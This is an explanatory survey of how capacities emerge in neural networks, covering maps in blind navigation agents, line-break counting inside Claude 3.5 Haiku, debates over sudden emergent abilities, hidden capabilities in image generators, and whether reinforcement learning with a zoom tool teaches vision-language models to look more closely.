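*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) looked for internal maps in simulated robots that had no vision. Each robot started at a random point in a digital copy of a real house and had to reach a goal, given as coordinates relative to the start. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. Its only sensor reported its own movement, which the software added up into a position and heading.

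The agent's network had a memory that it updated at every step, but no component designed to hold a map. The agent earned rewards for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. In houses it had never visited, it succeeded 95.1% of the time. Wijmans and colleagues also measured path efficiency, which compares the route with the shortest possible one and counts failures as zero. The blind agent scored 62.9%. A sighted agent from earlier work succeeded about as often but took shorter routes, scoring 83.0%. A simple program that walks towards the goal and follows any wall it meets scored 46%, even when the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall.

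The agent had also learned to detect collisions. If it tries to move forward and its position hardly changes, it has probably hit something. A linear probe on the agent's memory was 98% accurate at identifying whether the last action had caused a collision, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe using only ten of the 3,072 memory units reached 96%. This is an example of drawing a new distinction from an existing sensor, one of the three ways to extend a system's range.

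To look for maps, Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to take the agent's final memory and draw the floor plan within 2.5 metres of the places the agent had reached. The drawn and true plans overlapped by 32.5% on average. When the memory came from an untrained agent moved along the same path, the overlap was 12.5%. Some of the drawings included walls that the agent had never touched, such as the far side of a corridor. The drawing network must have supplied some of this detail, because it had learned what houses usually look like.

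They then transplanted the memory into a second agent and started it from the same place. This agent reached the goal with an efficiency of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent, and avoided the first agent's detours. It did equally well on the return journey. Second agents given an empty memory, or one from an untrained agent, scored only about 13 points lower than 85.0%, so they were also more efficient than the first agent. Those 13 points are therefore a better estimate of the memory's contribution than the full difference between the first and second agents.

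The transplant shows that the memory contained information about the house that a similar network could learn to use. It is less direct evidence about the first agent, because the second was itself trained to use such memories and so worked as an elaborate probe. The researchers tested the first agent more directly by limiting how far back its memory could reach. With only the latest observation, the agent almost never succeeded, and its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. The agent clearly used its long history, though not necessarily as a map.

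Changing the conditions also changed what the agents learned. An agent that trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the routes. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of maps in the memory of agents with a depth camera, and they suspect that sighted agents can solve the task in easier ways.

### The dispute over grid-like units

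Researchers have looked in networks for counterparts to grid cells, which are part of the navigation system in animals. A grid cell is a neuron that fires when an animal is at any of many regularly spaced locations, which together form a triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018 Banino and colleagues trained a network on path integration (keeping track of position from one's own movements) and found units with grid-like patterns. They then built a navigation agent that used these units. Cueva and Wei reported similar units the same year.

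Schaeffer and colleagues (2022), in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, disputed what such results mean. They trained networks with many different designs and settings, and argued that the grid patterns depended more on researchers' particular choices than on the path integration task. If they are right, the grid units are not evidence that learning to navigate is enough to produce a grid code, or that navigation explains why brains have grids.

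In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) had reached the more favourable conclusion that the grid is an effective code. They obtained grid cells in networks that navigate by vision "under a proper setting of training parameters", and grid-like behaviour in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. But a pattern that depends on the right settings and also appears without navigation is weak evidence that a network has learned to navigate. Wijmans and colleagues did not test whether their blind agents had grid cells, so their evidence that the agents form maps does not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

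### How a language model tracks its position in a line

The most detailed case concerns judging when a line of text is about to end. Many documents wrap their lines at a fixed width, and people writing them can see the margin approaching, though they hardly notice doing so. A language model trained on source code, emails and court rulings also needs to predict where the lines will break. But it receives only tokens, numbered pieces of text that average about four characters, and a token's number does not indicate its length.

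In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic investigated how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They rewrapped ordinary prose at fixed widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

In the main example, the text wraps at 50 characters and the current line has reached 42, ending with the words "also called". If the next word is "tin", it fits, bringing the line to 46 characters. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. To decide, the model needs the number of characters so far, the width of the earlier lines, the difference between the two, and the length of a word it has not yet written.

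The character count begins in the first layer, in attention heads, components that each apply their own pattern of attention. Several of them attend to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line and then spread their attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention still on the break indicates roughly how many tokens have passed, and the heads convert this into characters using the average token length. They then adjust the estimate for unusually long or short tokens. Each head covers a different part of the line. Predictions from the combined output of five heads in the first layer had an R² of 0.93 (the share of the variation in the true count that the predictions account for). With eleven heads in the first two layers, R² reached 0.97.

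A linear probe on the model's activity could read the count with an R² of 0.985, but the model does not store the count as a single quantity that grows with each character. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activity for each count from 1 to 150, the 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, similar to a helix, in a space of about six dimensions. A straight line would have to be extremely long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and giving each count its own dimension would require 150 dimensions. The curve avoids both problems but leaves neighbouring counts somewhat blurred: another set of probes had a typical error of five characters.

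The curved form also makes it easy to compare the character count with the line width. The model represents the width of earlier lines along a similar curve, and an attention head responds strongly when two representations point in the same direction. Some heads rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, so they respond when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. One head alone cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate.

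Late in the network, Haiku represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the likely next word along perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues set this boundary using average activity and tested it on real text, where it predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. Some of the remaining error comes from Haiku's wrong predictions of the next word.

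### Testing the mechanism by intervention

These findings could describe information that the model holds but does not use. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues first removed the part of the activity that encodes the count, at a single early layer, and compared the effect with that of removing a random part of the same size. Predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise, whereas general damage would have affected ordinary words as well.

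The second intervention was a substitution in the "aluminum" example. If *a* is the activity and μ(*n*) the average activity at count *n*, they replaced *a* with

*a* − μ(42) + μ(*c*)

for a range of false counts *c*. They did this in three early layers and changed the two last words consistently, so that "also" had a count six lower than "called". If the model uses the count, a low *c* should leave room for "aluminum" and a high one should force a line break. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter the model's decision. Removing and replacing the estimate of characters remaining gave corresponding results, with a specific effect on line breaks.

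Together the interventions are strong evidence that Haiku uses these representations to break lines. The ablation covered varied texts, but the substitutions covered only one example. Gurnee and colleagues leave parts of the process unexplained, including how the model combines several earlier lines into one width and how it handles words of more than one token.

Gurnee and colleagues first trained probes and patched activity, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They found the right ones with an automatic method that breaks activity down into features, patterns that recur across many texts. Ten of the features were each active over a particular range of the line, such as 35 to 55 characters. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular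 place.

### Visual illusions in text

Once they knew the mechanism, Gurnee and colleagues tried to make it fail. They searched a wider range of text for other uses of the counting heads and found that some of them, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, sometimes attended to "@@" instead. In git diffs, which list changes to code, "@@" marks a place where a line count might sensibly restart.

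The researchers then inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text, where it meant nothing, keeping the line the same length. The heads now divided their attention between the real line break and the "@@", and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a new line, which had originally been 79% likely. The illusion also worked when they asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter.

Any odd insertion might have confused the model, so the researchers tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same two positions. Most pairs moderately reduced the probability of a line break, but it remained the most likely prediction. A few disrupted the prediction severely, and most of those were related to code or served as separators. Pairs that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from its usual targets also tended to disrupt the prediction more. This correlation supports the explanation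 but cannot exclude other effects of code symbols.

Gurnee and colleagues cautiously compare this effect to human illusions of length, in which arrowheads or perspective lines make people misjudge a line's length. In both cases, a usually helpful cue may be misapplied. The model's illusion matters for measuring its capacity because it shows that the count depends on particular cues and that two stray characters can disrupt it, which high scores on ordinary prose do not show.

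### Line counting in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same ability in models that anyone can download, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often three of these models correctly predicted line breaks, and how well a linear probe could read the position in the line from each model's best layer.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | R² of the probe |
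|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 |

The two Pythia models show why a probe cannot replace a test of behaviour. The position was slightly easier to read from the smaller model, yet the larger one predicted line breaks far more often. Size did not explain the differences between model families, since GPT-2-XL is larger than Pythia-410m but got only 19.7% right. T-Tech attributes these differences mainly to the training data and how often it contained wrapped text. Its probes peaked in later layers than Anthropic's. It made no interventions, so it confirmed that the models contain the information but not that they use it.

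In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to bring its internal counts closer to an ideal helix, without scoring its predictions. Its average error in placing a line break fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training on the correct breaks reduced it to 4.6. One would expect improving the counts to reduce the error if the model uses them to place line breaks.

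A second task complicates that conclusion. Todd and colleagues gave the same model questions such as which month comes four months after June, and trained it to arrange its internal numbers on ideal circles. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. But when they copied only the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy reached only 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. Most of the improvement evidently depended on something else that the training had changed in the network.

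## Training experiments on when and why capacities appear

Probes and interventions on a finished network can show how a capacity works, but not when it arose or what in training produced it. To find out, researchers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, at many points in training and test each one. They also train sets of networks that differ in one respect, such as size, training data or random seed. The seed is a number that determines the network's starting weights and often the order of its training data. Training with several seeds is the closest equivalent to repeating an experiment, but it is expensive, so most published comparisons of large models use one run at each size.

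### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scores

The three-digit addition scores quoted earlier appear to jump suddenly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that such jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and an answer earns credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent,

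success rate = *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | All ten steps right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

As accuracy per step rises smoothly from 0.80 to 0.95, success on the whole task jumps from about 11% to 60%. The number of wrong steps, however, falls in proportion to the improvement. A short test exaggerates the jump. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per step would probably get none of the questions right on a 100-question test, so it would seem to lack the ability completely.

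Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scores. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only when the model ranked the correct option first. They then produced artificial emergence in small vision networks by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

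The same arithmetic removes most of the apparent suddenness from the gains in three-digit addition. If the answer is treated as three independent digits, the three models' scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. The first rise came with a doubling in model size and the second with a thirteenfold increase.

Not every case disappears this way. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, measuring both accuracy and the probability of the correct answer. Both measures began to improve only after the model's general prediction loss fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the jumps remain on tasks such as modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation. Schaeffer and colleagues had cautioned that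 they were not ruling out emergent abilities in language models, only suggesting that the published examples might be a product of the analysis.

### Runs that succeed or fail by chance

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds and found another source of jumps. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer.

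The share of successful runs rose fairly gradually with model size. But someone who trained only one model at each size could easily get a failure at one size and a success at the next, and see a jump. With other seeds, the same experiment could produce a smooth curve. There was also a real threshold, since no run succeeded below a certain size, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

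Repeating this with full-size language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, then trained it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs stayed near 0% on the exam because they had not learned to answer in the required format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Much of this "emergence" therefore came from learning how to take the test and is weak evidence of subject knowledge.

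### Attention patterns that appear abruptly

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when a capacity appears within a single training run. They studied Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Pythia's developers published 154 checkpoints from each run.

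In the main task, the model reads a sequence of numbers and then the same sequence without its last number, which it has to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned this. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The training step at which a model learned it varied widely with the seed. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next.

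The rise coincided with a change in certain attention heads, which had previously spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and another to the place in the first sequence that the model needed to copy from.

To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues ran the text through the checkpoint just after the rise and recorded where each head attended. They then imposed those patterns on the checkpoint just before the rise, without changing its weights. Doing this for up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint could evidently already do most of the computation the task required, but its heads did not yet attend to the right parts of the text. Because the researchers had picked the heads that most raised the correct answer's probability, the result shows that the patterns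 are enough to bring out the capacity, but not that each one is necessary. They found similar results on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two named people a sentence refers to.

An artificial task suggests why such patterns take so long to learn. The model reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 more, each the XOR of three of the original bits (1 if an odd number of the three are 1). There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16. Finding two of the right three doesn't help predict the output, because two bits carry no information about the XOR of all three, just as one bit carried none in the two-bit example. In training, the model's loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply each time it learned one of the output bits. In a harder version with eight relevant bits for each output, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps.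 When the researchers pushed its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in fewer than 1,000 steps.

### How far the two results conflict

Schaeffer and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, using scores averaged over many questions. Baherwani and colleagues followed individual models through training, testing one example at a time. Both can be right, because if a model learns each of 100 questions abruptly but at a different moment, its average score will rise gradually. Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing differed between examples of the same task, which is partly why they tested single examples.

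Schaeffer and colleagues thought the choice of score was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. But all-or-nothing scoring of long answers cannot explain a jump in the probability of a single token. A chart of that probability can still hide early progress, because a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 would barely show even though it would halve the log-loss. The XOR task is better evidence of real abruptness because the loss itself dropped suddenly.

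The attention study covers only simple tasks and models with fewer than half a billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether more complicated abilities in large models arise the same way. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still describes the question of whether such abilities appear suddenly as contested. For now, researchers can probably predict how often, and roughly how early, models of a given size will acquire a simple capacity, but not exactly when it will appear in a particular run.

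### The order in which visual capacities appear

Checkpoints can also show which of several capacities a network acquires first. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of BabyView, a collection of videos from head-mounted cameras worn by 34 young children, mostly at home. The network sees one complete frame and a random tenth of the patches of a frame from a fraction of a second later, and predicts the remaining patches. To do this well, it has to get the appearance of things from the first frame and their movement from the visible patches of the second.

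Nobody gave the network labels for depth or objects. Aw and colleagues measured these capacities by making a small change to the input and comparing the new prediction with the original. The table shows how much training each capacity needed to reach 80% of its total gain.

| Capacity | How the researchers measured it | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | Track points between a left-eye and a right-eye picture, where nearer points shift more | 4.6% |
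| Intuitive physics | Reveal where a hand moves and check what happens to the objects | 8.7% |
| Optical flow (where each point moves) | Add a white dot and see where it reappears | 17.4% |
| Object segmentation | Move one patch and see which pixels move with it | 69.8% |

The gain is the network's best score at any checkpoint minus a floor, which is chance for depth and physics and the untrained network's score for the other two. On the two-choice depth test, for example, a network whose best score was 90% would reach 80% of its gain at a score of 82%. The full training run corresponds to about 95 days of a young child's waking experience. On that scale, the network reached the 80% mark after about four days for depth and about 66 days for segmentation.

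Aw and colleagues warn against reading this as a clean order of development, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, scoring and how soon scores reach a ceiling. Depth came first even though their method calculates it from optical flow. The depth test requires judging only which of two points is farther away, so rough tracking may be enough, while the flow test requires locating a point to within a few pixels. A harder depth test might well reverse the order.

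The experiments on causes are easier to interpret. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it was trained on the videos only once and in order of the child's age. But hiding equal shares of both frames during training made the network much worse at all the tasks. The form of the prediction problem apparently mattered more than the variety of the videos. The capacities count as emergent because the objective rewarded only pixel prediction, but the researchers had to design each procedure for extracting them.

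### What text teaches a model about images

A language model can also learn things from text that later help it with images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) investigated which kinds of text help most. They trained 16 language models of 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, literature, law or food writing. They then connected each model to the same vision encoder, a separate network that turns pictures into numbers, and trained each model on the same images and questions in the same order. Any difference between the models' scores on images should therefore come from the text.

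The models that did best on tasks such as counting objects and judging spatial relations were trained either on text with a lot of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic papers, or on text that describes visible things, such as writing about art and food. Han and colleagues then varied the share of each type from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of text the same. Adding reasoning text helped until it made up about 75% of the mixture. A little visual description also helped, but adding more soon made no further improvement.

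From text, a model can gain background knowledge and practice in working through problems, which it can apply once an encoder supplies the picture. This fits the finding that reasoning text helped similarly with three different vision encoders. Perception depended more on the encoder and on later training with images. When the researchers removed perception questions from that training, scores for reading text and charts were among those that fell most. Of the text sources, general web pages were best for perception, especially of smaller objects.

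The differences were often small. The best mixture in the researchers' search averaged 32.7% on the image benchmarks and the worst averaged 30.7%. Every experiment used the same seed, and the runs of Zhao and colleagues varied enough that differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance. As a larger check, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The model trained on the mixture designed to help with images scored 38.6%, and the one trained on the mixture designed for language alone scored 37.3%.

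Han and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code reasoning in the training text rose from 0% to 100%, the share of logically sound explanations more than doubled, from 4.5% to 9.5%, but more than 90% were still unsound. The explanations also became more than six times longer, which may partly reflect the style of the training text.

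### Capacities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

All these experiments depend on a test to detect the capacity, and a test can miss it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) showed this with small image generators in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained the generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training pictures. To succeed, a generator had to treat size and colour as separate properties and combine them in a new way.

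With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs began to draw small blue circles reliably after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. Park and colleagues also tried two other methods on the same checkpoints. One exaggerated the colour value in the prompt, making it bluer than the blue used in training. The other strengthened or weakened the parts of the model's internal activity that represented a concept. Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps, so for 2,000 steps or more the generators could produce the right picture but did not do so reliably when given ordinary prompts.

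Neither method worked much before 6,000 steps, so the network must have learned something by then that the methods relied on. If they could force the right answer out of any network, they would have worked earlier. In another test, the researchers took the component that interprets the prompt from a fully trained generator and put it into earlier checkpoints. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. The generators already represented the concepts by then and only had to learn how to connect the prompt to them.

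The gap can last much longer. One generator trained on photographs of celebrities still could not draw women with hats from ordinary prompts after 2 million training steps, although interventions could make it draw them after about 500,000. Most of the evidence comes from simple artificial pictures, and Park and colleagues hypothesize that the finding extends to generative models in general.

A failed prompt, such as the one that asked Veo 3 to colour a scene by distance, is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capacity. The evidence is stronger if several prompts, interventions and a little further training all fail, provided the same methods succeed on a model known to have the capacity. The further training must be limited because, as with Vision Banana, more of it could teach the model the capacity.

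## Comparisons of the same model with and without visual tools

A model can also fail because its input lacks the detail it needs, and then no prompt or intervention will help. This often happens to vision-language models with large photographs, because they work from a shrunken copy. Since 2023, developers have let such models crop and enlarge parts of a picture while answering a question, and scores have risen. Researchers can check whether the models have learned to look more closely by testing the same trained model with and without the tool.

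### Why small details go missing

A vision-language model usually encodes an image once, before it starts to answer. The language model then works from the question and the visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that the vision encoder outputs. In *V*, Wu and Xie (2023) pointed out that developers often trained these encoders on images of only 224 × 224 or 336 × 336 pixels, and that larger images were shrunk to a similar size.

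The photographs in Wu and Xie's benchmark average 2,246 × 1,582 pixels. Shrinking one of that size to a width of 224 pixels reduces a road sign 40 pixels wide to about 4 pixels. By the data-processing inequality, the language model cannot recover the sign's lettering from the small copy, but the original file still contains it. If software crops the sign from the original and encodes it at a larger size, the model receives new information, much as a robot does when it moves its camera closer.

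Newer models lose less image detail. The tests in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) allow up to 16,384 visual tokens per image, enough for one token per 15 × 15 pixels of an average picture in Wu and Xie's benchmark. At that resolution, a crop may add little information, but it can still make the existing information easier to use because the target takes up more of the tokens.

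### One tool call

The crop tool in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works. Suppose a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, and the model must identify the colour of a cyclist's scarf.

1. Before the question, the software gives the model a description of the tool, known as its schema. The description specifies what a call must contain: a rectangle, a label for the object and the number of the image.
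2. The model writes some reasoning and then a call with the label "scarf" and the rectangle [620, 400, 680, 480]. The coordinates run from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the size of the image.
3. The software converts them to pixels, from 2,480 to 2,720 across and from 1,200 to 1,440 down, and cuts that 240 × 240 square out of the original. If it cannot interpret the call, it returns an error message.
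4. The encoder turns the crop into visual tokens, and the software adds them to the conversation, which still includes the whole picture and the model's earlier reasoning.
5. The model answers or makes another call, up to a limit of five responses.

The model only writes text, and ordinary code crops the image. But the model has to recognise when a closer view is needed, choose the right region, and interpret the cropped image.

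### From scripted search to learned zooming

Wu and Xie's system, SEAL, followed a fixed sequence of steps. A language model first determined whether the small copy of the picture was enough to answer the question. If it wasn't, the model listed the missing objects, and a separate search model looked for them. When the search model could not find an object in the whole image, it made a heat map of likely places, using common sense if the picture gave no direct cue. The program then divided the image into smaller pieces and searched the most promising ones first. To train the language model to report missing objects, Wu and Xie used 100,000 examples of questions that it could not answer from the picture.

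Wu and Xie's benchmark, often written V-Star, has 191 questions about small details in large photographs. Their guided-search system, SEAL, answered 75.4% correctly, compared with 45.0% for a similar model trained on the same data without search. GPT-4V scored 55.0%, people scored 99.0%, and guessing would give 36.0%. When Wu and Xie replaced the guided search with ordinary object detectors, the system still scored 62% to 63%, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on their search method.

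OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) presented o3, a model that could crop, enlarge and rotate pictures while reasoning. It scored 95.7% on V-Star, but OpenAI compared it with its own earlier models, which differed in other ways too, so the score does not show how much the zooming contributed. OpenAI also acknowledged that o3 made unnecessary tool calls and could misread a picture even when its calls were helpful.

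OpenAI did not disclose how o3's image reasoning worked, and other groups tried to build open versions. *InSight-doc* (2026) lists several, including DeepEyes and Mini-o3. To make DeepEyes, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by reinforcement learning without showing it any examples of zooming. The reward was

reward = accuracy + format + bonus,

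where the model received the bonus only if its answer was correct and it had zoomed at least once. In early attempts, the model had rarely zoomed and had often chosen poor regions. Besides adding the bonus, the researchers filtered the training questions about small details, keeping those that a zoom to the right place would solve. During training the model went from zooming ineffectively to zooming often, and then to zooming selectively. It scored 90.1% on V-Star, up from 71.2%.

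Zooming was not an emergent capacity in the sense used here, because the objective explicitly rewarded it. Zheng and colleagues say the ability "emerges natively", and Qwen2.5-VL could already give the coordinates of objects in a picture. But the researchers supplied the tool, its description, the bonus and questions that made zooming worthwhile. Some of the model's habits, such as comparing two regions or zooming in to confirm a guess, could more reasonably be called emergent, because no part of the reward specified them.

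Mini-o3's developers took a different approach. According to *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (Helm and Gurevych, 2026), they first trained the model extensively on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning with no reward for using the tool. They allowed at most six tool uses per question during training, but the model could make good use of more in testing. *InSight-o3* (2025) attributes this partly to a training technique that encourages longer interaction. So neither DeepEyes nor Mini-o3 learned to zoom from rewards for correct answers alone.

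DeepEyes improved by 19 points on V-Star, but that figure combines the effect of zooming with everything else the model learned in training. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* separates the two by repeating the training with the released code and testing the resulting model with and without the zoom tool. HR-Bench is another test of detail in very large pictures.

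| Replicated DeepEyes | V-Star | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 85.5% | 71.5% | 69.9% |
| Without the tool | 83.3% | 73.5% | 68.9% |

The difference on V-Star is about four questions, and on HR-Bench 4K the model did better without the tool. With the tool, the replicated model scored lower than the original, so it may also have been worse at zooming. Even so, most of its improvement on V-Star did not depend on having the tool at test time.

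### The gap and its four parts

Ma and colleagues developed the most detailed version of this comparison. They test a model at many points in training, each time under two conditions. In the tool-free condition, its instructions do not mention the tool. In the tool-available condition, they include the description, and the model may call the tool or not. Then

gap = tool-available accuracy − tool-free accuracy.

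A model's accuracy with and without a tool can differ by the same small amount whether the tool changes almost no answers or corrects many and spoils nearly as many. Ma and colleagues therefore count the questions that the model answers correctly in only one of the two conditions, and separate those where it called the tool from those where it did not.

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right without the tool. With the tool available, these answers change:

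| | Wrong answers that become right | Right answers that become wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls the tool | Call gain: 12 | Call harm: 4 |
| The model does not call it | Schema gain: 1 | Schema harm: 1 |

The model now gets 60 + 12 + 1 − 4 − 1 = 68 questions right, so the gap is +8 points. In general,

gap = call gain + schema gain − call harm − schema harm.

Answers can change even when the model doesn't call a tool, because the instructions are different. For instance, the tool's description may distract the model, though Ma and colleagues caution against attributing these two terms solely to the description.

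Each term is also a product of three factors. Suppose the model calls the tool on 30 of its 40 failures and fixes 12 of them. The call gain is then

0.40 (share of questions failed) × 0.75 (how often it calls) × 0.40 (how often a call works) = 0.12.

If further training raises tool-free accuracy from 60% to 80% and leaves the other two factors unchanged, the call gain falls to 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.06. The model uses the tool as well as before, but it has half as many failures to fix. A shrinking gap therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has become worse at using the tool.

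### What training changed

Ma and colleagues applied this method to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no specific training with a crop tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a model of similar size that did. They trained both by reinforcement learning on about 15,000 questions, rewarding only correct final answers. The table gives averages over six benchmarks, in per cent. The last two rows cover only questions on which the model called the tool.

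| | Qwen2.5-VL before | Qwen2.5-VL after | Qwen3-VL before | Qwen3-VL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-free accuracy | 48 | 63 | 53 | 69 |
| Tool-available accuracy | 42 | 65 | 61 | 74 |
| Gap (points) | −6 | +2 | +8 | +5 |
| Tool-free failures fixed | 10 | 13 | 41 | 37 |
| Tool-free successes broken | 40 | 4 | 16 | 7 |

Ma and colleagues added up the size of the change in tool-free accuracy at every training checkpoint, and did the same for the change in the gap. Changes in the gap made up 30% of the combined total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. These shares ignore direction, so they don't measure how much the tool contributed to the improvement. The gap actually shrank for Qwen3-VL, and although it rose by 8 points for Qwen2.5-VL, 6 of those only made up for the harm the tool did at the start.

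The clearest improvement was that calling the tool caused fewer errors on questions the model could solve without it. Qwen2.5-VL got 40% of these questions wrong when it called the tool before training, and 4% after. On questions the model failed without the tool, the success rate of its calls changed much less. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to "safely coexist" with the tool rather than master it. Extra opportunities to look can hurt a model, as extra movement did for Claude Opus 4.8 when it had to locate photographs.

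As a model's tool-free accuracy rises, the questions it still fails are increasingly the difficult ones, so a constant success rate for tool calls on these failures could hide an improvement. To account for this, Ma and colleagues also followed the questions that each model had failed at the start. Tool calls on these questions succeeded much more often after training, but by then the models could solve many of them without the tool. On the questions that the models still could not solve without it, the success rate of calls hardly improved.

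After training, Qwen3-VL still scored 5 points higher with the tool than without it. Two doctoral students and another model, Gemini 3 Pro, examined the cases where a tool call had fixed a failure. They agreed that the crop had helped in 93% of these cases for Qwen3-VL but only 63% for Qwen2.5-VL, so some of Qwen2.5-VL's successes may have had little to do with what was in the crop.

### Training without the tool

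Ma and colleagues repeated the training with no tool. Compared with training with the tool, tool-free accuracy ended 0.8 points higher for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.3 points lower for Qwen3-VL. Practice at zooming was therefore evidently unnecessary for the improvement in tool-free accuracy. If it had taught the models to perceive better in general, training without the tool should have produced lower tool-free scores.

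Ma and colleagues kept the vision encoder frozen during training, so the tool-free gains of 15 and 16 points came from better use of the same visual tokens. Those tokens already contained much of the missing detail, but the language model could not use it before training.

Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the type of question. More than a quarter of the training questions came from the Mini-o3 project, which also produced three of the six benchmarks. Ma and colleagues removed training images that closely resembled test images, but similar questions about different images would have remained.

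Helm and Gurevych found a similar result with different training questions. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL without a tool, and its average score on four benchmarks rose by 15 points. Mini-o3, which started from the same model but had a tool, improved by 18.6 points. They conclude that about 80% of Mini-o3's improvement did not come from using tools.

That percentage depends on the starting score. Helm and Gurevych measured 57.8% for the untrained model on HR-Bench 4K and 50.9% on HR-Bench 8K, while Zheng and colleagues measured 68.8% and 65.3%. On V-Star and the two HR-Bench tests, which both groups used, the share that training without tools can explain is 78% with Helm and Gurevych's starting scores. With those of Zheng and colleagues it is about 62%, which is lower than the published figure but still more than half.

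The starting gap varies even more between studies. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL with a tool available scored 74.9% on V-Star in Ma and colleagues' tests and 15.7% in Helm and Gurevych's. Some of the harm that training later removes may therefore come from how researchers present the tool and process its calls.

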